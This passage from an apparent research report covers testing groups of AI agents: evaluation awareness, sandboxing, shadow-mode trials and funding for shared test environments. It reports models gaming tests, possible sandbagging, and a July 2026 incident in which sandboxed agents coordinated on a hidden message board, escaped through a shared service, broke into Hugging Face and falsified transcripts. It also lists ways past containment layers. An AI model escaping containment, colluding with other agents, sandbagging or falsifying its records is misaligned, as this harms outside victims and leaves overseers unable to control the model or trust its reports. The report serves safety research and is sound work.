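| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model mistook replayed conversations for tests about as often as it mistook real ones, and it recognised conventional tests almost every time. Obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions, explained most of these judgements. Some of the 5% were reasonable guesses, because the users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The figures near 100% cover standard benchmarks and purpose-built alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but not OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts from real conversations.

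A model that can recognise a test may not think about it while it works. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every AIME problem when asked, but its reasoning mentioned grading or oversight in fewer than 2% of them. Replay had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In pre-release testing, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the previous replies, and it might notice the difference. The sample left out coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for agents that work with tools for hours.

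### What system cards of late 2026 report

Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It quotes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be weighed alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

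Anthropic's models show a similar rise. The company's card for Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 means that the model's internal signals linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, which is a stronger finding than recognition alone. However, cheema objects that the card doesn't report how large the effect is or whether the model behaves better or worse when it recognises an audit.

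*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence that models notice tests is much stronger than the evidence that noticing changes what they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews two relevant studies. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

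A model's guess about the purpose of the test appears to matter more. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real sessions with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

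When the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. The gap could also arise if harder cases led to more wrong guesses, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment that varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

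OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models scoring better in the test tended to do better in real use, although the test cases only approximately matched real ones and six models are a small sample. The test was therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often each would ignore a warning.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models found an effect in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the share for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The line doubled the apparent improvement between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points.

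The author calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one line in one task. It is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the line told the model both that it was being tested and that the test was of its behaviour. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in its grading, so its good conduct in the honeypot is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

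Visible grading can also make behaviour worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet, unless the researchers told it that they would grade the task and made a grader visible. Nobody would release a model trained this way, so the experiment is evidence that a model can behave worse when it sees a grader, but not of how common this is.

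A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as a possibility in tests of dangerous abilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Mowshowitz suspects it in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, where OpenAI's tests found little progress and one outside firm found large improvements. That disagreement is weak evidence on its own, because the tests may have asked different questions. He also sees possible signs of sandbagging in the model's answers to SecureBio, another outside tester, and in some of its work for AISI.

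Testers cannot apply a single correction because the effect runs in both directions. The warnings test made six models look worse than they were in real use, while adding one line made Fable 5.2 look better. A correction that worked for last year's model could increase the error for this year's.

### Suspicion in a group

These studies all examine models individually. No published study appears to have measured whether one agent's suspicion that it is being tested spreads to others, or whether scripted or identical counterparties make agents suspect a test. OpenAI tests whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, but this does not address either question. OpenAI's models also tried to obtain information about the evaluation during their July 2026 escape from a cybersecurity test, but that incident did not measure whether suspicion spreads between agents.

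A group of agents has more chances than a single agent to notice a test. Suppose each of ten purchasing agents has a 5% chance of concluding that the orders are a drill. If they judge independently, at least one will do so in about 40% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If all ten run on the same model and see the same signs, the figure could be as low as 5%, but all ten would reach that conclusion in those runs.

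If one agent suspects a test, the effect on the others depends on whether the agents talk. In Magistrali and Shani's experiments, a committed minority changed the decisions of whole populations of agents, so an agent that kept insisting the orders were fake might sway the others. Those experiments were about alerts, though, and agents may respond differently to a claim that they are being tested.

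A group of agents would also find contradictions more easily than a single agent. If a language model imitates the suppliers' stock system and one reply in a thousand contains a visible contradiction, an agent that makes 300 requests has a 26% chance of meeting at least one. Ten such agents have a 95% chance between them. They can also compare answers, so they would notice conflicting stock figures even if neither figure looked odd alone.

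An agent may also recognize a test from how its counterparties behave. The simulated customers in Zhou and Sun's study tended to give their details all at once and were more polite than people. Recorded traffic around a simulated airspace sector never responds to the agent. Counterparties that all behave alike are a less reliable sign, because ten shops that bought the same purchasing software would meet copies of their own agent in the real market. If a tester gave those counterparties different styles to make them look natural, the twin would model that market less accurately.

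Testers could measure how suspicion spreads between agents with the paired runs they already use for resilience. In one run, a shop's agent tells the others that the orders look like a drill. In the matching run, it sends a message of the same length about the weather. Any consistent difference in the other nine agents' orders would be the effect of the suspicion. Testers should also check whether agents mistake real work for a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.38% of real conversations to be tests, and an agent that takes a real order for a drill might handle it carelessly.

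### Remedies and their limits

Replaying recorded real data has the best evidence behind it, since it brought GPT-5.2's recognition rates close to those in real use. But an agent that calls tools needs new responses whenever it departs from the recording, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the simulation even when the task is real. OpenAI also notes that outside evaluators generally cannot obtain users' conversations because they are private. If a group of agents has never worked together, it has no recording to replay.

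Testers can also add the clutter that rebuilt office software lacks, such as irrelevant messages. Anthropic builds some scenarios from transcripts of its own staff's work and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. The company admits that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect and that its models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect. It therefore cannot be sure when a scenario is realistic enough. A setting that convinces one generation of models may also look artificial to the next.

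Another sign of a test is a missing history, which testers can address by supplying a long one. A hardware shop that has supposedly traded for ten years should not have an empty order book, and its purchasing agent should not begin with a blank memory. The tester can copy a real history, which brings privacy problems, or generate one. A generated history needs deliveries, payments and emails that agree with one another over hundreds of entries, and each entry could introduce a mistake.

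None of these measures removes every sign of a test, so testers also need to know how much the remaining signs affect agents' behaviour. They can run the test with different signs present and report the range of results. If a model is already in use, they can also compare its test results with its behaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track this gap.

Researchers have also tried to change a model's recognition of tests directly. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that this requires access to the model's internals, which firms that rent a model from a developer usually lack. The method may also work less well on models that developed the behaviour without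 being trained to. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

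## How is a test kept from causing harm outside it?

Most ways of making a test harder to recognise bring it closer to the real world. An agent with live prices, a working email account and genuine customer records has fewer clues that it is being tested, but more ways to affect people who never agreed to take part. A digital twin can also cause harm through its forecasts, because they lead to changes in the original. If a twin of the ten hardware shops can place orders automatically, an agent practising in it could buy 1,000 real crates of screws.

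Testers therefore have to cut or guard the return link and every other connection. Computer-security specialists call this isolation a sandbox. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) write that AI researchers use the word more loosely. They sort the environments called sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins, cyber ranges for practising attacks, environments that give software agents tools, and trials that a regulator supervises. None of these labels guarantees isolation, and joining two types can weaken it. Linking a simulator to a cyber range, for example, allows more tests but also opens a new path for commands and data.

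Singh and colleagues require testers to measure containment. The evidence includes a network diagram, records of who had access, and tests of the emergency stop. They grade it as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and a claim about deployment can score no higher than the weakest evidence it depends on. If an agent completes nearly every task on imitation websites, but nobody has checked whether its permissions would hold on real accounts, the support for letting it use real accounts is graded "absent". The grades are the researchers' judgements and cannot be converted into a probability of harm.

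### How much to let through

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of boundary around a whole market of agents. An impermeable sandbox has no connection to the internet, real money or critical infrastructure. This gives the strongest protection but limits how realistic the market can be. A semi-permeable sandbox has a few channels that its operators define, monitor and can close. Data come in through approved services, and a person checks payments, messages and code before they take effect outside.

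The Google DeepMind researchers consider the semi-permeable design more practical for testing. Its drawback, which they call the leakage problem, is that the channels that make the market useful by letting it affect the world are also possible escape routes. For the ten shops, a tester might let suppliers' real prices in each morning and hold back every outgoing order.

People can check only a limited number of agents' actions. If ten agents each send 30 orders and messages an hour, checking them at a minute per item would occupy five people full time, and they might soon approve items without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues expect this problem, and add that a highly capable system might try to manipulate the reviewers. They propose automatic circuit breakers, which slow or halt trading when, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumps. Their paper presents a design and reports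 no trial of such a market.

### Six layers and their gaps

No single barrier is reliable enough, so testers combine several.

| Layer | In a test of the ten shops' agents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | The agents' computers cannot reach the internet or the shops' own systems | A shared service inside the network has its own connection out |
| One-way data feed | Live prices and stock levels come in, and nothing goes back | The data include customers' names, or text that misleads an agent |
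| Imitation credentials | Log-ins and payment cards work only in the replica | Somebody leaves a real password in a copied file |
| Limits on actions | Any order above 200 crates waits for a manager | Many small orders add up to a large one |
| Monitoring | Software reads the agents' actions and reasoning, and alerts staff | Nobody responds, or nobody understands what the alert means |
| Stop control | One switch halts every agent | Tasks that an agent has handed to others carry on |

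The stop control has to work even when everything else has failed. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot whose stop command goes through the same software queue as its other commands, so if the queue jams, the stop command gets stuck too. A separate safety relay that cuts the power avoids this problem. For software agents, the equivalent is a switch outside the system they run on. Singh and colleagues also recommend testing what happens after a stop. If the parcel firm halts its fleet at noon and restarts it at three, the vans should not begin by carrying out the noon instructions.

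Groups of agents are harder to stop than single agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent can leave the work it delegated to others running, so overseers have to keep track of every delegated task. They also propose giving each agent its own sandbox inside the larger one, so that faults cannot spread freely between agents.

Layers of safeguards, like agents that check one another's work, add much protection only if they fail for different reasons. If the network isolation, the spending limit and the monitor all run on one computer, an agent that gains control of that computer defeats all three.

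The risk of escape also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past every layer. A test with ten agents will almost certainly stay contained, but with 10,000 agents there is a 63% chance that at least one gets out. If that agent can tell the others how, they don't have to find the way themselves.

### How a hacking test reached a real company

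Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to use a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), it switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

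Some of the agents escaped OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI traced it to the test, the broadcaster KQED reports.

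Three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the visit was short and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. The report is still the most direct evidence available of how a large group of agents can defeat containment, because it concerns a real test that harmed a real victim.

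Much of the failure came from the internal system that all the agents' separate sandboxes used to download software. That system had its own internet connection and let users see traces of one another's activity, so a flaw in it could let agents reach both the outside world and one another. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found and combined flaws that nobody knew about. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, the sandbox was semi-permeable, and its one open channel lacked adequate monitoring.

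Switching off safeguards was a reasonable way to measure ability, and AISI did the same for its cyber range. But a monitor that only reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff need not lower the agents' scores. OpenAI already used such monitors on other work but did not run them on this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods by studying this incident.

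The tasks pushed the agents towards extreme measures. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and METR found that some were impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the test offered no safe way to do so. They also wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the secret string, and METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

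Resilience tests can also push agents to act without permission. A tester who cuts off both suppliers to see how the ten shops' agents cope has given them a task they cannot complete. The tester should count "I could not buy the screws" as a proper answer and expect some agents to look for screws in places they have no permission to use.

OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service. The managers who handled the outage did not know what the message board meant, so staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The agents were in contact again on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

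The message board changed how individual agents behaved. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A test of one agent alone could have shown the hesitation, but not how easily a message from an unfamiliar agent overcame it.

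Containment failures can also spoil the results. Agents that share discoveries are no longer independent trials, so their success rate does not show what one agent could do alone. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Testers need a second record that the agents cannot reach, such as a log the network keeps.

OpenAI has since started redesigning its networks so that one compromised service does not open a path to the internet. Its monitors now cover every training run or evaluation with tools that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also training models to report broken tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

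According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. California wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation. CBS News' *California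 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the case singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources suggest that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The act exempts some research, but lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these tests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the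 companies' replies to its questions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### What a twin can give away

Even an isolated test can do harm if the twin's contents leak. An accurate twin contains information that a business normally keeps private, such as its prices, stock levels and weak points. If the agents run on a model hosted by an outside provider, everything they read in the twin also passes through that provider's servers.

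Deleting the secret figures from the files doesn't fully protect them, because agents can work them out from how the twin behaves. Suppose a twin shared by ten rival shops includes a supplier that accepts any offer at or above a secret minimum between €8 and €10 a crate. An agent offers €9, then keeps halving the remaining range, going lower after each acceptance and higher after each refusal. Eight offers are enough to find the minimum to the cent. A real supplier would notice the pattern and might stop replying, but in a twin the agent's owner can reset the run and try again.

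Inventing one plausible minimum and using it in every run is safer than adding a random amount to the real minimum each time, because anyone who repeats the run often enough can average the random amounts away. If the typical error is 20 cents, the average of 100 runs would be accurate to about 2 cents. With an invented minimum, the twin can still show whether the agents all rush to the same supplier, but it will forecast prices less accurately. Hua's network of electric vehicles avoids some of this loss of accuracy by sharing predictions instead of raw data, although a long series of predictions may still reveal an owner's habits.

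Attackers could also use a twin to plan an attack, because a twin of a company's network shows which computers connect to which, and which lack security updates. Somebody who stole a copy could rehearse the attack repeatedly without setting off an alarm. The attacks in AISI's cyber range took long enough for a security team to notice, but an intruder who had already rehearsed could skip much of the exploration. A stolen copy of that range would not expose a real firm, because the company in it is fictional. The results of a resilience test need similar protection, since a saboteur who read that the parcel fleet stops when one depot's computer fails would know which computer to attack.

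A live connection adds to these risks. Singh and colleagues warn that attackers may target a twin's data feeds, software, communication links and physical equipment. False readings are particularly hard to spot. If someone feeds false stock levels to the shops' twin, the agents will be tested against a situation that never existed, even though the log records the test completely and accurately. Owners should therefore guard a detailed twin at least as strictly as the original, and operators of shared facilities need rules about which users may see which details.

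### From the twin to real use

A well-contained test doesn't settle how agents will behave outside it, so developers usually release them in stages. Singh and colleagues propose stages much like those Reid and colleagues recommend, but separate tests with the real software from tests with the real hardware. Each stage replaces an assumption with something real, so it needs new protection. For example, a delayed message that spoils only a simulated result at one stage can move a powered robot arm at the next.

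A useful step between a twin and a trial is to run agents on live data without letting them act. Engineers often call this shadow mode. NATS's planned trial with digital copies of live flights is an example. In the hardware shops, each agent would read the morning's real prices and stock and record the order it would place, while the managers placed their own orders as usual. The agents should have no working credentials for the suppliers' systems, because they could ignore an instruction not to place orders.

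Shadow mode exposes agents to events that nobody thought to include in the twin, such as a supplier changing its price list halfway through the day. It can also reveal some group failures if testers add up the agents' proposals. For example, on the morning of North's price cut, all ten agents would propose to buy from North, and the tester would foresee the shortage.

In shadow mode, however, the agents' orders have no effect. North does not raise its price in response to orders it has not received, and no shop runs short because of them. The next morning, the agents start again from the stock that the managers' orders produced. Shadow mode therefore tests each day's orders separately, much as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests one reply at a time, and may miss a failure that builds up over several weeks.

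Only a trial in which agents really act can show those effects, and its results depend on how many shops take part. If only one of South's customers hands its purchasing to an agent, North can still fill every order after its price cut, as in the single-agent test. If a second joins, North falls 100 crates short. A firm that adds one shop at a time will meet this problem while it is still small, rather than at full size after going straight from one shop to ten. Adding one of North's own customers would reveal nothing, because that shop already buys from North. The trial should start with the shops whose behaviour the agents are most likely to change.

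Spending limits and a manager's approval reduce the harm from mistakes during a trial, but each manager sees only one shop's order. In the second week of the example, an order for 140 crates from South looks sensible to a manager whose shop is 40 crates short. Somebody has to watch the total ordered across all the shops and have the authority to pause all the agents.

A short trial cannot rule out rare failures. After 20 working days without a serious problem, the daily chance of one could still be about 14%. Firms that need stronger evidence can limit the agents' authority for longer and continue monitoring after the full release. They should also decide in advance which changes send the agents back to shadow mode. These should include a new version of the underlying model, because the earlier results came from a different model.

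## Who should pay for shared test environments?

Whoever runs a trial of the ten hardware shops' agents must be able to see every order and pause every agent. If one chain owns the shops, its head office can do both, and can also pay for a digital twin to test the agents beforehand. If ten rivals own them, nobody has the records, authority or budget to do this.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by how much authority the agents' owners share. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may run agents under agreed rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. The report identifies who is in a position to act on each failure, and a single firm can do less when the owners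 share less authority.

A shared test environment is a twin, replica or simulation in which several organisations test their agents, together or in turn. The argument for public funding is that firms would build too few of these environments on their own. So far, this argument rests more on economic reasoning than on evidence, because the programmes that could test it have barely begun.

### A shortage that nobody pays to prevent

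Suppose the shortage after North's price cut costs each of the ten shops €10,000, and a joint test that would reveal the danger costs €50,000. The test is worth buying for the shops as a group, since it could save them €100,000, but no shop would pay for it alone to save €10,000. If nine shops pay for the test and start splitting their orders, the tenth avoids the shortage without paying. It can even keep buying everything from North at the lower price, because North then receives orders for only 550 crates.

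A shop that paid for the whole test would have a reason to hide the result. Knowing that the others were about to rush to North, it could buy from South and receive all the crates it ordered. It would lose this advantage once the other nine learned of the danger. If all ten ran private tests and drew the same conclusion, they would all buy from South, and the shortage would move there.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) adds a legal reason. Companies fix failures that lose them customers or bring lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. When the actions of several agents cause a failure, it is unclear who is liable, so the failure may go unmanaged.

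Private solutions are still possible. Ten shops can sign a contract and pay €5,000 each. A marketplace operator has an easier task, because it sees all the orders, loses business when buyers can't get what they want, and can make a joint test a condition of joining. But thousands of firms would struggle to negotiate such a contract, and the open internet has no operator to impose one.

Governments could also change the rules on liability instead of paying for tests. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published a memo based on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. According to the foundation's *New Memo*, it proposes liability rules, insurance and procurement standards to encourage responsible behaviour, and calls for sandboxes that test how agents behave with other systems, including whether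 they collude. The memo has no legal force and no funding. Liability would give each shop a reason to test, but a court would have to work out which agent caused what, and each firm holds only its own agent's records.

Private funding is harder to secure for collusion tests because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the firms gain from collusion. Sellers have no reason to buy a test that might end it, however cheap, and a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not want one either. Tests for collusion therefore have the strongest claim on public money, and competition authorities are their natural users.

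### Testing against invented rivals

A firm that tests its agent alone has to build imitations of the agents it will meet, and these are guesses because it cannot see its rivals' instructions, stock or spending limits. If ten firms each imitate the other nine, they build 90 imitations in total. In a shared environment, each firm supplies its own agent, so only ten are needed. For 50 firms, the totals are 2,450 imitations or 50 agents.

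Testing against an invented agent also hides misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations may attach different meanings to terms such as "delivery" or "authorise payment". A firm that writes the instructions for both its own agent and an imaginary supplier will usually use these terms the same way in both, so the test will pass without revealing the problem.

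Joint testing between organisations would expose such problems. Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each firm commits by agreement to take part in tests of the whole system, using a shared environment that approximates real use. The firms run these tests before deployment and repeat them afterwards. They can also plant a compromised agent to see whether its malicious instructions spread between firms, which a test of a single agent cannot reliably show. If the agents draw on a shared resource, such as water in a reservoir, the firms can simulate them together to see whether they would drain it.

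These are descriptions of possible controls, not results from trials between firms. The report makes no policy recommendations, and publishing it does not commit the Australian government to any action.

A joint test is informative only if firms submit the agents they use. A firm could submit a cooperative version and then deploy a greedy one. The host could discourage this by recording a digital fingerprint of each agent, a short code that changes if the agent's model, instructions or settings change. An auditor could later compare it with the fingerprint of the agent in use.

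A private company could also host the shared environment. StrongDM and Virtue AI already sell replicas of office software, and a vendor with ten rival customers could test all their agents in one environment. But the rivals would have to trust the vendor with their pricing instructions, and the exercise might count as a way of exchanging prices under competition law.

AI developers face similar legal doubts when they cooperate. On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising outside assessments of their safety practices and regular meetings on standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that the accord may let the companies discuss safety without antitrust concerns, and that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The accord's main commitments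 concern each company's own models, so they do not create a place where different companies' agents can interact.

AI laboratories have better test data than vendors do. OpenAI, for example, can replay real conversations that outsiders cannot obtain. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. A joint test by those three would therefore cover most of the underlying models, but not the instructions that each customer adds. Each laboratory also has a stake in how its own models score, and a private test can harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

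### What a trusted test is worth to its builder

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a formal argument that private firms spend too little on valid tests. They write about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. In their model, the producer of a benchmark captures only a share α of the value that it creates for society. It therefore stops spending when

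α × (value to society of the last euro) = 1 euro

whereas society would benefit from further spending until the last euro brought a full euro of value.

Suppose that spending I million euros on a test environment creates 10√I million euros of value. Society gains most when spending is €25 million, because one more euro then adds one euro of value. A vendor that captures a fifth of the value maximizes its profit by spending only €1 million, and one that captures half does so by spending €6.25 million. With the first vendor, the net gain to society is €9 million instead of the maximum of €25 million.

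My invented figures exaggerate or understate the problem depending on α, which Esposito and Zhang do not measure for test environments.

 The model proves that a producer who captures only part of the value will spend too little, but not by how much.

The owner of a test environment can charge for entry, unlike the owner of a published benchmark, so fees can cover much of the running cost. Test results are harder to sell. If a test shows that splitting orders prevents shortages, any shop can copy the rule without paying. Evidence that an environment predicts real behaviour also helps everyone who uses similar environments, including competitors of the firm that paid for the study.

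Insurers might help pay for shared test environments, because one insurer may cover the losses of many firms. If the same company insures all ten shops against shortages, it stands to lose €100,000, so a €50,000 test is worth buying. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers support a research body for AI agents, like the one insurers fund to study car crashes. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity.

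The precedents show that private industries can pay for shared testing, but AI insurance is at an early stage. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from AI agents falls under policies that were written for other purposes and don't price it in. They also advise insurers to exclude some losses that could hit many customers at once, such as those from the failure of a model provider. Insurers would save no money by preventing the losses they exclude. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the market that Trout and colleagues propose.

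Developers have also pooled some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, including one on overseeing networks of agents. The fund supports research projects, not a permanent facility.

### The $10 million call

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder), the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for research on interacting agents, the largest joint offer specifically for such research. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists test environments as one of four priorities, alongside the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to deal with one another, and oversight. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling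 AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* calls the lack of realistic, reproducible environments the first major bottleneck, because without them researchers cannot easily compare work on the other three priorities.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* gives five criteria for these environments.

| Criterion | What the funders want | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable | A realistic number of agents with varied tools and knowledge | Every added agent costs money, and large groups can behave unlike small ones |
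| High-fidelity | The behaviour of the most advanced agents, not a coarse abstraction | The most advanced models tend to be the most expensive to run |
| Externally valid | A principled account of when to trust the results outside the test | Researchers have not yet compared agents with different principals in a test and in real use |
| Safe and secure | Dangerous group behaviour that stays inside the test | Agents may find routes out that the testers did not know about |
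| Reproducible | Conditions that let researchers compare methods | Language models vary their answers, and live counterparties change |

The first two criteria are in tension. The funders suggest using smaller models, trained to imitate the most advanced ones, in large simulations. Researchers would have to check that the smaller models fail in the same ways as the advanced ones, since the choice of model changed the results in the Beer Game and in tests with simulated customers.

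The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers one- or two-year grants in two sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere can lead a project, while companies can only join as partners. Applicants have to show a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes a commercial solution unlikely. This requirement tests the argument for public support on each project, which is better than relying on a general claim that markets fail.

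The call creates duties only for the grant winners. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce awards in the autumn. By early December they did not appear to have announced any. If they divided the full $10 million equally among the four priorities, test environments would receive $2.5 million, enough for two grants of the maximum $1 million and one of $500,000. This could pay for prototypes, but probably not for a facility that thousands of firms use.

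Short grants are a particular problem because test environments go out of date. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test question best separates good models from bad ones when its difficulty matches the ability of the strongest models. The question loses value as models improve and as developers train on it or similar questions. They cite the SuperGLUE benchmark, on which models passed human performance within 18 months.

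A test environment for groups of agents would become less useful in the same way. If the ten shops' agents trained repeatedly on North's price cut, they would learn to split their orders when North cuts its price, but might still fail when a strike closes South. Esposito and Zhang recommend that an independent body keep a protected pool of test items, renew it with steady public funding, and publish its procedures but not the items. Firms would then know how the body scores their agents but couldn't train them on the test items.

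### ARIA's Arena

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sets aside about £10 million over three years for the Arena, a shared environment in which agents from different teams carry out tasks with one another. ARIA plans to renew its tests continually. The Arena's funding is about a fifth of the £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme. Much of the rest goes to tools and theory, in awards of £100,000 to £3 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

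According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the Arena will be a physical space in Britain where agents run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, and others will win rewards for finding weaknesses. Each team will therefore deal with counterparties it did not invent. The Arena is not a digital twin, because it does not copy any particular market. Contestants who want a prize may also behave differently from firms that want repeat customers.

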